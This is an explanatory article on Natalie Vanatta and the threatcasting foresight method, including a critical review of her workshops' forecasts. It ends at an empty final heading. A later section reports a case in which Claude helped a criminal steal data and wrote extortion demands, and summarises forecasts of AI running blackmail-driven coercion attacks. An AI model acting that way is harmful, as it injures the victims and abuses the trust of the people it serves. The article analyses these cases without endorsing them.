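# Natalie Vanatta's work on threatcasting and emerging technology threats

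## Vanatta's posts, publications and editorial work

Natalie Vanatta is a US Army cyber officer and applied mathematician who worked at the Army Cyber Institute, a research organisation at the US Military Academy at West Point. She is best known for her work on threatcasting, a workshop method in which small groups imagine a threat ten years ahead and work backwards to identify actions and warning signs. With Brian David Johnson, a futurist at Arizona State University, she applied the method to military problems, wrote several of the main accounts of it and edited a book series on it.

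Threatcasting is a form of strategic foresight, the study of alternative futures as an aid to planning. *Threatcasting*, a technical note by Vanatta and Johnson (2018) in the *Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation*, attributes the field's growth in the United States largely to military needs after the Second World War. Vanatta and Johnson argue for a new method partly because earlier forecasts have a poor record. They quote Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, who told West Point cadets in 2011 that in predicting the next military engagement since Vietnam, "We have never once gotten it right." They argue that cyber conflict is even harder to predict because the warning signs are less clear and the adversary need not be a state. They present threatcasting as a way to lay out many possible futures early enough for an organisation to act on them, not as a way to predict which one will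 happen.

### Career

Vanatta holds a doctorate in applied mathematics and degrees in computer engineering and systems engineering. The fullest account of her career is the biography on Springer's page for *Threatcasting*, her 2021 book with Johnson and Cyndi Coon. By then she was a lieutenant colonel with more than twenty years of service. She had led a platoon in Germany, commanded a company in Kuwait and served as a battalion operations officer in Italy.

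Those early postings are undated, but several of the later ones have dates. In 2017 Vanatta was a major and the institute's deputy chief of research. *A Widening Attack Plain*, a paper she wrote with Johnson for the hacker convention ShmooCon, lists her with that rank and title. An undated conference speaker's biography lists the same title. She was a Distinguished Visiting Professor at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, in 2017 and again in 2021.

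By October 2018, when the technical note appeared, Vanatta was an Academy Professor at the institute and had been technical director of Joint Task Force Ares, which US Cyber Command created to fight Islamic State online. While writing about the threats of the late 2020s, she was also leading 01 National Cyber Protection Team, a defensive unit that worked on the country's critical infrastructure. The podcast GovCast interviewed her about threatcasting as both professor and team leader in an undated episode.

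In 2021, Vanatta was Emerging Technologies Research Team Lead at the institute and an adjunct associate professor at Columbia University. Web and news searches found no dated source confirming a later post, so her post in 2026 is unknown.

### The Army Cyber Institute and the Threatcasting Lab

The Army Cyber Institute is the Army's cyber think tank. In her biographies, Vanatta described her work there as bringing companies, universities and government agencies together on cyber problems the Army will face in the next three to ten years, to prevent strategic surprise. The institute's more immediate work includes studies of how weaknesses in infrastructure could disrupt the Army's ability to project forces, which the Army's principal cyber adviser has pointed to, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's principal cyber advisor says cyber key to preparing for future fight*. Much of that infrastructure,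 such as power grids and transport networks, is privately owned. The institute also works with participants in the Army secretary's cyber seminar on their research papers, as the Army reported in *Secretary of the Army's Cyber Strategic Seminar examines cyber policy*.

Johnson, Vanatta and Coon (2021), in *Threatcasting*, trace the method to the chip maker Intel, where Johnson was chief futurist in the early 2000s. Intel needed about ten years to design, develop and deploy a microprocessor, so it had to anticipate what people would want from computers a decade later. Johnson worked out steps for moving toward good futures and away from bad ones, and threatcasting grew out of the second part. The US Air Force Academy later used it to explore cyber warfare, lethal autonomous devices and nuclear proliferation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it on wildfires and earthquakes, which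 the agency could not prevent but could prepare for.

On this account, Vanatta helped apply the method, which she did not originate, to the Army's cyber problems and wrote it up so that others could follow it.

The Army Cyber Institute first used threatcasting in August 2016, when it brought together 25 people from government, the military, universities and industry for a two-day workshop on the digital threats of 2026. On 14 February 2017, Arizona State University opened its Threatcasting Lab, which its global security initiative and School for the Future of Innovation in Society had established to host and manage the partners' Cyber Threatcasting Project. The following week, the institute's *Threatcasting Report and Lab Series Envision Threats and Solutions* (2017) announced the report of the 2016 workshop and a longer programme.

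The partners planned to hold ten workshops over five years, two a year, alternating between the east of the country (West Point and Washington) and the west (Tempe and San Francisco). Each workshop would produce a report with specific actions, milestones and outside indicators, which the partners would share with the government, companies and the public. The first workshop under the plan took place in Tempe in May 2017 with 47 participants, and Vanatta and Johnson used it as the worked example in their technical note. The announcement covers only what the partners intended, so it cannot confirm that they held all ten workshops.

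The Threatcasting Lab describes its mission as providing teaching and expertise on threats ten years in the future and connecting military, academic, industrial and government communities. By 2021 its chief of staff was Coon, an artist by training who runs a company called Laboratory5.

### Publications

Johnson is co-author of nearly everything on this list, which runs in order of year.

- *A Widening Attack Plain* (2017), the ShmooCon paper, presented the results of the August 2016 workshop to security practitioners. A full report with the same title came out that February.
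- An article in *IEEE Computer* (2017), a magazine for computing professionals.
- *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (2017), written with Johnson, was an essay for Future Tense, a project on technology and society that the magazine *Slate* ran with Arizona State University and the think tank New America.
- *The New Dogs of War* (2017), a technical report on weaponized artificial intelligence, came out of the May 2017 workshop. Johnson was first author and Vanatta second, with several colleagues.
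- The technical note of 2018 set out the method in four phases and followed one small group through them.
- Vanatta and Johnson (2020), in *Threatcasting in a Military Setting*, a chapter in a handbook of military operations research, applied the method to supply chains, with one case from the technology company Cisco and one from Army logistics officers.
- *Threatcasting* (2021), with Johnson and Coon, is the book-length treatment. Its first half explains the method and its second half is a handbook for running it with a large group, with a small group or alone.

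The technical note is the best guide to what Vanatta's own discipline contributed. It opens in the first person singular with an example from an introductory course in mathematical modelling at West Point, so Vanatta presumably wrote that passage. The example is Admiral King, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, who in 1941 used a mathematical model to decide which ships the United States should build first to fight a war in two oceans. Vanatta and Johnson wrote that cyber problems are harder to model this way, and proposed threatcasting as a substitute. It produces qualitative models, each a structured story about one person in one place facing one threat. They hoped that others could make these models quantitative, and described a 2018 thesis in which a West Point cadet had begun to turn one workshop future into a computer simulation.

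In the handbook chapter, Vanatta and Johnson made a more specific case to operations researchers, who use mathematics to choose among courses of action. Such an analysis can compare only the alternatives that someone has thought to include, and they argued that threatcasting could add threats and futures that the usual procedures do not identify. They said explicitly that foresight tools are exploratory and not predictive. The claim that threatcasting adds possibilities is easier to defend than a claim that it forecasts well, but its value is harder to test, because a longer list is an improvement only if the additions are worth an analyst's time.

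Descriptions of the method became more detailed over these years. The note has four phases, the chapter adds a preparatory "phase zero", and the book runs from phase 0 to phase 5, with a separate phase for delivering the findings. The book also has exercises and a full practice project on a future public health crisis. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, welcomed this level of detail in his foreword, writing that most people in the field are practitioners who are often too busy to record how they work. He also judged the method sound because it matches the competencies that a professional body for futurists had identified in 2017. His opinion is informed and comes from outside the lab, but forewords are usually favorable.

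Vanatta has also written about defence more broadly. She began a column for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, with the US Constitution, writing that providing for the common defense is one of the only tasks it requires of the federal government. She called this task the government's "foundational truth and purpose." In their ShmooCon paper, Johnson and Vanatta argued that the military cannot defend every digital, social and physical target by itself, and that industry, universities and the public would have to share the work.

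### Editorial work

Vanatta's documented editorial role is co-editing the book series *Synthesis Lectures on Threatcasting* with Johnson. Morgan & Claypool published the first volume, *Threatcasting*, in 2021, and Springer later reprinted it. Vanatta and Johnson wrote that volume with a third author.

The Army Cyber Institute also publishes The Cyber Defense Review, an open-access, peer-reviewed journal on cyber operations, which would be a natural place for one of the institute's senior researchers to do editorial work. The journal covers subjects from strategy and tactics to history, ethics and law. It is meant as much for people who conduct or manage cyber operations, in the military and in industry, as for scholars.

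The journal reviews articles differently depending on their type, according to its author template on Overleaf, an online writing service. Research articles run from 3,000 to 12,000 words, must state a research question and a method, and go through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Professional commentaries run from 2,500 to 6,000 words and argue from experience, and their reviewers know who wrote them. Senior leaders write a third kind of piece by invitation only.

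The editors give commentaries extra scrutiny because AI writing tools have made general summaries of cybersecurity topics easy to produce. Authors need not disclose using these tools to polish their language, but they must declare any substantive new text, code, tables or figures the tools generated. The editors also check every submission with research integrity software and can reject a paper before review for faults such as invented references.

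Outside scholars sometimes share the editing. Three U.S. Naval War College professors guest-edited a December 2025 special issue on the future of US cyber forces. They weighed reviewers' comments on the research articles and made sure authors answered them, the college reported in *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Partners with The Army Cyber Institute* (2026).

Carine Lallemand is the journal's Executive Editor in 2026. According to The Cyber Defense Review's *OUT NOW*, her editorial in the first issue of that year covers twelve months of changes to the journal's editorial process and publishing systems. A page from the venture firm Team8 lists Deborah Karagosian, a West Point graduate and combat veteran, as Editor-in-Chief. Because the titles differ, both women may hold posts at once, but the Team8 page is undated, so it doesn't show who is Editor-in-Chief now.

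No source found lists Vanatta in an editorial role at the journal. Her biographies from 2017 to 2021 mention her teaching, research and command posts but no editorship there. This is weak evidence that she didn't have one, since short biographies often leave out seats on editorial boards. The journal's mastheads from those years would show whether she did.

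## How a threatcasting workshop works

In their 2018 technical note, Vanatta and Johnson divide threatcasting into four phases. Participants carry out the first three together over one or two days. They turn expert talks into lists of points, build stories from those points, and work backwards from the stories to possible actions. The organisers do the fourth phase, the analysis, after the participants leave.

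The published worked example comes from group 1214 at Threatcasting West 2017, a workshop on artificial intelligence in Tempe. *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the groups' worksheets unedited, and group 1214's differs from the worked example in a few important places.

Participants work in groups of three or four, small enough for everyone to speak. Most should be practitioners who know how an organisation would disrupt a threat or recover from one. The organisers also invite a few outliers, such as trained futurists and younger people. The 47 participants at Tempe came from organisations including the US Secret Service, Army Cyber Command, Intel, Lockheed Martin, Capital One, several universities and two military academies, according to the Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2019).

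Every story is set ten years in the future. Vanatta and Johnson chose ten years because most of what ties people to the present will have ended by then: a political administration, an executive's appointment, their boss's tenure and their current projects. They thought only science fiction would make sense much further out. Ten years also falls into a gap in Army planning, beyond what operational forces consider and before the long-range work of Training and Doctrine Command begins. These practical reasons are sensible, but they aren't evidence that people foresee threats better at ten years than at five or fifteen.

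### Research synthesis

The first phase starts with expert inputs, which are 10- to 15-minute talks on how a field may change over the next decade. The organisers choose the themes by asking senior leaders and outside thinkers what worries them most, or what nobody is working on yet.

The Tempe workshop used six talks as inputs. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell talked about how to interrogate AI, and the writer Sam Harris talked about how to build it without losing control of it. Dave Gioe covered human intelligence gathering in a digital world, Paul Thomas covered economics, and Andre LeBlanc covered the use of AI in industry. Vanatta gave the sixth talk, which summarized ideas from interviews with various experts.

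Each group then filled in a worksheet on one talk, listing its main points, what each implied for the future, whether that was good or bad, and what to do about it. The organisers combined these sheets into one numbered list per talk.

Vanatta and Johnson trace this phase to the Delphi method, in which a coordinator polls experts separately, shows them a summary of the answers and polls them again. Threatcasting keeps the range of expert opinion, including contradictions, but has no second poll, so the experts can't correct participants' interpretations of their talks. Vanatta and Johnson regard these interpretations as an improvement on Delphi, but the interpretations can also introduce mistakes. One point on the list for LeBlanc's talk defines "Moore's Law" as the rule that human knowledge doubles every 12 months, when the law is about the number of transistors on a chip.

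### Futurecasting

In the second phase, each group rolls a 20-sided die to pick one point from each list. The dice are there to stop people from choosing points that suit the future they already expect. In Vanatta and Johnson's account, group 1214 drew these six:

- AI is one more expression of what it means to be human.
- There is an unregulated race to build the first super-intelligent AI.
- People with security clearances are at more risk than ever.
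- Organisations must re-examine their economic and risk models.
- The next generation of AI will learn and adapt by itself, and will reach a "singularity".
- A society of modern separatists will reject AI and digital life.

The group's worksheet lists the separatists as a seventh item, a wild card. The sixth roll gave the group a question from Vanatta's talk about whether anyone will still be able to run covert operations once sensors are everywhere. The group also rolled to decide whether its adversary would be a criminal organisation or a state, and got a state.

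The worksheet allowed five minutes for the dice and fifteen to invent a person and a threat. Group 1214 invented Gill Bates, a technology billionaire whose AI distributes electricity efficiently around cities. A childhood friend is president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country, and Gill moves there in 2024 with a team of American researchers. The team studies the electrical grids of neighbouring countries to help the AI learn.

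In 2027 a robot army attacks one of those neighbours, hitting the power stations and distribution centres most important to its grid. Gill recognises that the army is using the AI, because a system that can identify where a grid most needs power can also identify where an attack would do the most damage. The friend has been passing the technology to the government. Gill appeals to the United States for help, while the army invades a second country and begins to strike targets outside the AI's original purpose.

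Vanatta and Johnson call a research-based story like this a science fiction prototype. Their use of stories to loosen fixed assumptions comes from scenario planning, which compares several different futures. Their attention to second- and third-order effects comes from the futures wheel, a diagram that traces the consequences of one change outward. Groups begin with what the threat does to one person and work out the threat from there.

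They then go through the same event from the adversary's side. Group 1214 decided that the host country would lack expertise in AI and robotics, so it needed Gill. It would also need a manufacturer that was in on the plan, because "if they build tanks without seats it may raise alarms." Moderators, usually trained futurists, go from group to group and question whether the stories are plausible.

The dice had less influence on this story than the procedure suggests. The race for a powerful AI and the secret military project are easy to recognise in it, but security clearances play no part in the plot, and the separatists appear mainly in the title, "Revenge of the Luddites". Another group at Tempe took all six of its points from LeBlanc's talk, which defeats the purpose of drawing from six lists.

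### Backcasting

The third phase, formally called "time-phased, alternative-action definition", is a form of backcasting, which means starting from an imagined future and reasoning backward to the steps that lead to it or prevent it. Threatcasting groups start from a future they want to avoid, whereas planners have mostly used backcasting to find a path to one they want.

Each group looks for gates and flags. A gate is an action within the defenders' control that could disrupt the threat, reduce its harm or help recovery. A flag is an event outside their control that signals the imagined future is approaching. The event should be hard or impossible to reverse. Group 1214 proposed three gates and three flags.

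| Gates | Flags |
|---|---|
| Identify AI research that has both civilian and military uses, and warn the researchers | Market forces and public demand speed up AI development |
| Secure national infrastructure and build backups for critical systems | Private companies match the abilities of states in space, cyber and other operations |
| Make AI research an open, collective effort that no country or company controls | The host country has plenty of money but little technology or regional influence |

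Vanatta and Johnson call the third gate aspirational. It also works against the first, since open research would give the host country much of the expertise it had to import. The group's own timetable points the other way: by 2022 the United States was to restrict American researchers from doing weaponizable AI work overseas. For 2022 to 2026 the group wanted a kill switch and a force without networked equipment, the "Equipped With Only Kinetic System" troops. (The initials spell Ewoks, the forest creatures in *Star Wars*.)

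The flags are weaker than the gates. A flag should be an event, but all three describe conditions or gradual trends, so an observer would struggle to say when one had occurred. One of them, market forces driving AI development, was already happening in 2017.

Other groups had trouble with the exercise too. One made a corrupt Chinese commander its main character and listed the commander's own moves as gates, including using Islamic State as a distraction.

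### The organisers' analysis

After the Tempe workshop, four researchers spent 30 days reviewing the stories, gates and flags separately, without sharing their thoughts, so that no dominant personality could steer the others. They also added details from their own expertise. They then met for one day, compared results and chose the three most interesting threats and three or four broader themes. Over the next 60 days they researched these ideas, expanded the proposed actions, rewrote some of the futures as finished stories and produced the report. Gill's story became the basis for one of the report's three main threats, the "AI Weapons Factory".

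Having the four work separately before they meet is a good safeguard that many expert panels skip. But "most interesting" is a loose standard for choosing threats. Vanatta and Johnson also don't report how often the four agreed before meeting, so readers can't tell whether four other people would have found the same threats.

The best evidence on this point comes from Brown's (2021) Arizona State University dissertation on the analysis phase, *Thinking Like a Futurist*. Brown asked four experienced threatcasting analysts to think aloud as they reviewed a set of scenarios about public health after a pandemic, then interviewed each for about an hour. The analysts shared some habits, which is unsurprising because Johnson had trained all of them. Brown also found differences, which she attributed to life experience and saw as a source of insight. These differences also suggest that a report's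 conclusions may depend partly on who wrote it.

The organisers influence the material before they analyse it, because they choose the experts and participants, who, as Brown points out, generate all the data. At Tempe, Vanatta's talk produced the longest list, with 20 points, and Vanatta was also one of the report's four authors, who were presumably the four researchers. Vanatta also set limits on the stories, telling participants that whatever they believed about machines taking over the world, "I can guarantee it's not gonna happen in the next 10 ..." The report prints the talk in full, so none of this was hidden. Still, when an idea from the talk reappears in the stories, that is not independent evidence that the idea is important.

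### How much the dice cover

Vanatta and Johnson write that the dice ensure randomness and expand the range of possibilities. By their count, the six inputs yielded 19, 15, 10, 15, 11 and 20 points. Taking one from each list gives

19 × 15 × 10 × 15 × 11 × 20 = 9,405,000 combinations.

Groups normally repeat the second and third phases three or four times with new rolls. At that rate, 47 people in groups of three or four would form 12 to 15 groups and produce 36 to 60 futures. The Tempe workshop produced 22, or one for roughly every 430,000 combinations. The report prints them in two workbooks, one for each day, so most groups seem to have completed about one story a day.

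The 9.4 million figure overstates the real variety. The list for Thomas's talk in the 2017 report has 11 points, not 15, which brings the total down to about 6.9 million. Many points also repeat each other, because several groups took notes on the same talk. Harris's list has three versions of the claim that we are nowhere near the peak of intelligence, and Vanatta's has three points about the end of Moore's law.

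A sample of 22 stories can easily miss an uncommon threat. The number of stories matters more than the fraction of possible stories they cover, which is why pollsters can learn a good deal about a country of millions by asking a thousand people. If a certain kind of threat would appear in 5% of all the stories participants could have written, the chance that 22 randomly chosen stories would all miss it is 0.95²², or about 32%. For a threat that would appear in 1% of stories, the chance is about 80%. Threatcasting is supposed to find threats that others have overlooked, and a sample this size is most likely to miss those. The stories also aren't a random sample, since the dice choose only the starting points and people who have just heard the same six talks supply the rest.

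The analysts look for themes that were prominent in the talks but missing from the stories, and Brown argues that these absences are often more revealing than what the stories contain. Reading meaning into them is also risky with only 22 stories, because some will be due to chance.

### Detail and probability

Threatcasting groups add as much detail as they can, following the worksheets' advice that "the power is in the details." This invites the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983 as the tendency to judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone. This is always a mistake, because whenever both things happen, each one happens. In one of their experiments, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between Washington and Moscow than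 other forecasters gave to the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, so the longer story seemed more likely.

Gill's story has the same structure. The percentages below are invented, and probably generous.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A wealthy state recruits an American AI team | 50% | 50% |
| It turns the team's work to military use | 40% | 20% |
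| It secretly builds a robot army | 20% | 4% |
| The army attacks a neighbour's power grid | 20% | 0.8% |
| A childhood friend of the team's leader passed on the technology | 10% | 0.08% |

The friend's betrayal explains how the government got the AI and gives the story a villain, but it also makes the story ten times less likely.

Vanatta and Johnson reasonably reply that they look for patterns across many stories and don't predict any single one. In the example, there is a 20% chance that a state recruits a foreign AI team and turns its work to military use, however unlikely Gill's own story may be. A gate that blocks this step would help against every story that includes it. Built In's *What Is Threatcasting?*, an article for the technology industry, likewise says the method's main value is more resilient products and systems, not prediction.

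This reply justifies looking for gates, but it doesn't give a way to rank the threats, because a pattern that appears in many stories may only reflect what the speakers talked about that morning.

In their conclusion, Vanatta and Johnson consider what anyone could have foreseen in 1935 about the atomic bombs of 1945. They write that threatcasting is no crystal ball, but that it could have brought planners "closer to a Hiroshima prediction than most." They offer no test of this claim, and it is hard to think of one, since nobody can now run the exercise without knowing how the war ended. An example that Johnson and colleagues mention in the 2017 report also counts against it. In 1914, 24 years before physicists discovered nuclear fission, H.G. Wells published a novel about the destructive use of atomic weapons. People could therefore imagine the bomb without a workshop, but planners in 1935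 had no reason to take Wells's story more seriously than all the others, and threatcasting doesn't supply one.

### Proposed checks and outside evidence

Vanatta and Johnson proposed ways to test the method. Teams could check whether their nearest flag had occurred on time and, if not, ask why. If someone had carried out a proposed action, teams could ask whether it had the intended effect. An automated tool could search the internet for signs of the flags and update the models. Vanatta and Johnson presented these as possibilities and reported no results.

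The first check would be difficult with flags like group 1214's. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an account of one large study of past forecasts, explains that a forecast can count in a test of accuracy only if it names a technology, an event and a time frame. The Tempe worksheets had time windows for milestones, 2018 to 2022 and 2022 to 2026, but not for flags. Adding a date to each flag would have taken the groups a few minutes and made later scoring much easier.

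In a 2018 thesis, West Point cadet Nolan Hedglin began a third kind of check. He had taken part in the Tempe workshop and proposed agent-based modelling, in which simulated people and devices follow set rules and the researcher observes how they interact. His test case was a future from the 2016 workshop in which refrigerators wrongly order so much milk that the supply chain delays parts for a port's radiation detector, and a dirty bomb gets through. Hedglin had diagrammed how users, attackers, defenders and machines would interact, and had started a proof of concept using Repast, an open-source toolkit. When the note appeared, he was still planning to run the simulation, and a web search found no later account of a finished model. A working version could have shown which gates mattered most within the scenario, but not how likely the scenario was.

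A search found no independent evaluations of threatcasting. A review discussed in fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* also found little evidence that foresight methods in general work, despite their growing popularity in business. fp21, a think tank concerned with how foreign policy is made, treats this as a reason for caution but not for abandoning the methods, and says the field has shown little interest in testing itself. This may be partly because the field relies heavily on practitioners, who have clients to serve. Hines (2025) also notes this reliance in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*.

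Brown's dissertation is the most detailed study of threatcasting found in this search, but it is not independent and does not test the method. Johnson sat on the dissertation committee, the Army Cyber Institute sponsored the degree, and Brown begins with the stated assumption that the method works. In support, Brown notes that Cisco and the Army used workshop futures and that several government agencies kept working with the lab, which is good evidence of demand. Brown counts a project as successful if its recommendations are feasible and meet the aims set at the start, so a workshop could count as successful even if none of its threats ever came close to happening.

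## What the workshops forecast, compared with 2026

The West Point workshop of August 2016 looked ahead to 2026, so its forecasts can now be assessed. Any assessment of the Tempe workshop of May 2017 is still provisional because that workshop looked ahead to 2027.

Vanatta's role is better documented for these two workshops than for any other, and it is clearer for 2017, when she was second author of the report. The cover of the 2016 report names only Johnson, "with other participants", and Vanatta appears in the list of 25 people who took part. She presented the findings with Johnson at ShmooCon. An appendix to the report reproduces a worksheet that she and three colleagues filled in, so some of the 2016 forecasts can be traced to her group.

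### A Widening Attack Plain

Security specialists call all the points where an attacker could get into a system its "attack surface." Johnson and Vanatta changed "surface" to "plain," meaning open ground that widens as computers spread into more of life. They divided the plain into four areas. Data attacks steal or leak information. Social attacks use information about particular people to influence or ruin them. Physical attacks shut down something like a power grid, and kinetic attacks make a machine do harm or open a gap for a second, conventional attack.

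The workshop forecast that by 2026 there would be "blended" attacks that crossed several of these areas. In one of its 14 scenarios, refrigerators order milk so that a dirty bomb can get through a port. In another, hospitals rely on robots to control patients' pain, and a subverted chip from a foreign factory makes the robots increase the pain.

The organisers grouped the threats into two clusters. The first, "War on Reality", is about false data. Their example was three years old. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported an attack on the White House, and US shares briefly lost $136 billion in value. Johnson and Vanatta worried less about people believing lies than about automated systems acting on false data before anyone had checked it.

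The second cluster is "Efficiency is Easy to Hack". Companies automate to save money, and an attacker who knows what a system maximises can exploit it. In the milk story, the logistics software prioritises the most profitable deliveries, so the attackers only have to place profitable orders. Johnson and Vanatta added that designers often treated security as an afterthought, and that the government did not protect many of these systems the way it protected the energy grid.

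Both clusters describe a mechanism, which makes them more useful than a general warning about cyberattacks. Other expectations in the 2016 report are less specific and don't fit together well. One is that "everyone can hack", because attack tools will be as easy to buy as apps, and another is that attacks will grow linearly, with attackers and defenders as evenly matched as they were in 2016. Someone added "but is this a good assumption" in brackets after the second, and it probably wasn't if the first expectation was right.

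Participants proposed 16 actions, sorted by how much control the Army would have over them:

- **Direct actions** included promoting an encryption standard for critical infrastructure and strengthening face-to-face ties, so that communities could still function after a catastrophic attack.
- **Collaboration** included a national centre to which the public could report threats, and an AI fact checker that would score information by how likely it was to be true.
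- **Influence** included work on international norms, research into AI that can explain its decisions, and a public campaign modelled on the anti-drug advertisements of the 1980s.

The direct actions would be easiest, but Johnson and Vanatta advised putting more effort into the other two groups. That advice follows from their map of the plain, much of which the Army can't defend. They thought it would often be inappropriate for the Army to act against social attacks unless they targeted soldiers or their families.

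Under the milestones, the Army was to finish a pilot study called "Cyber Citizenship 1.0" and design a framework for the reporting centre by 2020. By 2024 it was to hand the citizenship work to a charity, extend cyber drills to megacities and write detailed requirements for the centre. Other 2024 milestones, such as a single data stream shared by all government agencies, were far outside the Army's control.

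These milestones measure whether the Army carried out its plan, not whether the threats were real. It is also hard to tell whether the workshop deserves credit for later developments. In 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which accepts reports from companies and the public. The agency is close to the reporting centre the participants wanted, but its creation would count as a success for the workshop only if the workshop had influenced the decision.

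### Six flags from 2016

The 2016 report lists 24 flags, from a hack of the game Pokémon Go to the collapse of the European Union. None has a date or a probability, so the only test is whether each event had happened by 2026. Participants did not claim that every flag would occur, but Johnson and Vanatta wrote that a missing one could mean something was wrong with the imagined future, so it is fair to check them.

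The table deliberately mixes hits, misses and flags that nobody can score. Its totals are therefore no guide to the other 18.

| Flag, as worded in 2016 | What would count as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Reversal of net neutrality policy" | Regulators repeal the rules | Hit, 2017 |
| "Global Recession" | World output per person falls over a year | Hit, 2020 |
| "Cyber as its own service" | The armed forces merge their cyber units into a new service | Miss, as of the end of 2025 |
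| "United States actually responds to a cyber attack with a physical (kinetic) force/attacks" | A US strike that the government publicly links to a cyberattack | Miss; no well-known case |
| "Election hack or information hack around the election" | A hack that makes people doubt an election | Not a forecast |
| "'Cyber 9-11' or media equivalent" | Unclear | Too vague |

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular sites. Vanatta's group listed their reversal as a flag in August 2016, before the presidential election, and the Federal Communications Commission repealed them in December 2017. The forecast was correct, but the repeal was easier to reverse than a flag should be. The commission restored the rules in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

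The recession was also on her group's list. World Bank economists count four global recessions between 1950 and 2015. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years was

1 − e^(−10 × 4/66) ≈ 45%.

Anyone could have given a recession nearly even odds without holding a workshop. A pandemic caused the one that occurred, and the group did not explain how a recession would bring its cyber threats closer.

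Vanatta's group also raised the idea of a separate cyber service, which was still being debated in December 2025, when The Cyber Defense Review published its special issue on the future of US cyber forces. The Pentagon gained the Space Force as a new service in 2019.

The flag about a physical response was supposed to show that the United States had lost its supremacy in cyberspace, because it had to answer a digital attack by killing people. The best-known case since then was in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building used by Hamas hackers and said it had already blocked their attack. A country can evidently bomb hackers while it is winning online, so this flag might have misled planners if it had occurred.

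The election hack is a less impressive forecast than it first seems, because stolen Democratic Party emails had appeared online in July 2016, a month before the workshop. The Army Cyber Institute announced the finished report the following February, and by then this flag included a link to a December news story about Russian hacking. The worksheet from Vanatta's group lists "November 8th, 2016", the date of the election, as a separate flag, but the published list leaves it out.

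"Cyber 9-11" could mean an attack that kills thousands or one that dominates the news. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers emptied petrol stations. The forecast arguably came true in the second sense, but clearly not in the first.

### The two main threats in 2026

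The Colonial attack supports the general idea of a widening plain, since a digital crime led to a physical shortage. It is weaker evidence for "Efficiency is Easy to Hack". The attackers encrypted office computers, and people at the company decided to stop the fuel, whereas in the milk story the attackers trick an automated system into working against its owners.

"War on Reality" has a closer match in aviation, where bad data does reach automated systems that then act on it. Since 2023, aircraft flying near conflicts in the Middle East and around the Black Sea have often received false satellite signals that make their navigation systems show the wrong position and sometimes set off false collision warnings. The technique was known well before 2016, so at most the workshop predicted that it would become more common.

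AI-made political messages are a more visible example, but they match the 2016 report's forecast less closely. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged automated calls to New Hampshire voters in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged Democrats to skip the state's primary. The calls were meant to deceive people, whereas the report focused more on machines that act on false data.

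Specialists still take the 2016 concern seriously. Small Wars Journal's *The AI Battlespace* (2026) examines how attackers could use AI to manipulate information systems that people trust, and the Atlantic Council lists poisoned training data and spoofed sensors among the ways to attack military AI. Both describe what an adversary could do, so they are better evidence that such attacks are plausible than that they are already happening.

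### The New Dogs of War

The title of the 2017 report comes from Mark Antony's speech over Caesar's body, in which he foresees war breaking down the order that protects people from one another. Johnson and colleagues thought AI could similarly break down that order by making surveillance and blackmail cheap.

First, an AI combines a person's social media, medical records, location data and appearances on security cameras into one profile. A human investigator can follow only a few people at a time, but the AI can profile everyone who works at a bank, along with their families. The attacker then looks for someone with a secret or a weakness and blackmails that person into helping from inside the bank. In one story, a stranger on a train shows a Goldman Sachs programmer a compromising video and tells her to insert code into the bank's trading software.

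Johnson and colleagues argued that researchers were neglecting this kind of weapon because attention went to superintelligence and killer robots. They expected a human to make the threats in most cases, but thought an AI might eventually run the whole attack, like ransomware that demands sabotage instead of money.

Part of this has happened. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a criminal had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations. Claude helped choose what to take and wrote extortion demands designed to frighten each victim. The case doesn't support the more distinctive forecast, that AI would find vulnerable employees and turn them into agents, because the criminal wanted money and threatened organisations.

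The second threat was the "AI Weapons Factory", which the organisers developed from group 1214's story. Inspectors can look for a nuclear weapons programme by tracking plutonium, centrifuges and physicists, but Johnson and colleagues feared that an AI weapons programme would look like a video game studio, need few raw materials and be almost impossible to identify from outside.

The point about raw materials has turned out to be wrong for the most powerful models. Training them takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and the United States has restricted exports of such chips since 2022. The 2017 report also suggested that governments debate registering AI hardware, which now looks more practical than its authors' pessimism about indicators would imply. Their worry is still justified in another way, because a data centre can reveal how much computing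 power someone has but not how they use it, and adapting a finished model for an attack takes far less equipment than training one.

Group 1214 called for identifying AI with both civilian and military uses. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a partly similar rule, which required licences to export the most powerful closed models to many countries. It dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. The rule treated commercial AI as a security matter, but it covered finished models, whereas the group had imagined researchers abroad who did not know what they were building.

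The third threat, "Careless Destabilization of National Security", covers job losses, collapsing trust in technology and a public backlash against AI. Johnson and colleagues considered it careless to track such problems without changing how companies develop AI. They added that a rival who achieved "true" AI even a week before the United States would gain a significant advantage. They did not define "true" AI, so no one will be able to check this claim in 2027.

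Johnson and colleagues wanted the United States to be first, with government funding on the model of the Manhattan Project, and to explore an international body to keep AI from being weaponized. These goals are in tension, because other countries may be slow to accept oversight from a country that is trying to beat them. The 2017 report does not address this problem.

The smaller proposals are better matched to the threats. Whistleblower programmes would give blackmailed employees a safe way to come forward, which would take away some of the blackmailer's power. Limits on any one person's access to data would reduce what a coerced employee could do. Ports that relied on AI would keep human spot checks and use separate systems for inspecting and receiving goods.

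### Vanatta's own reading

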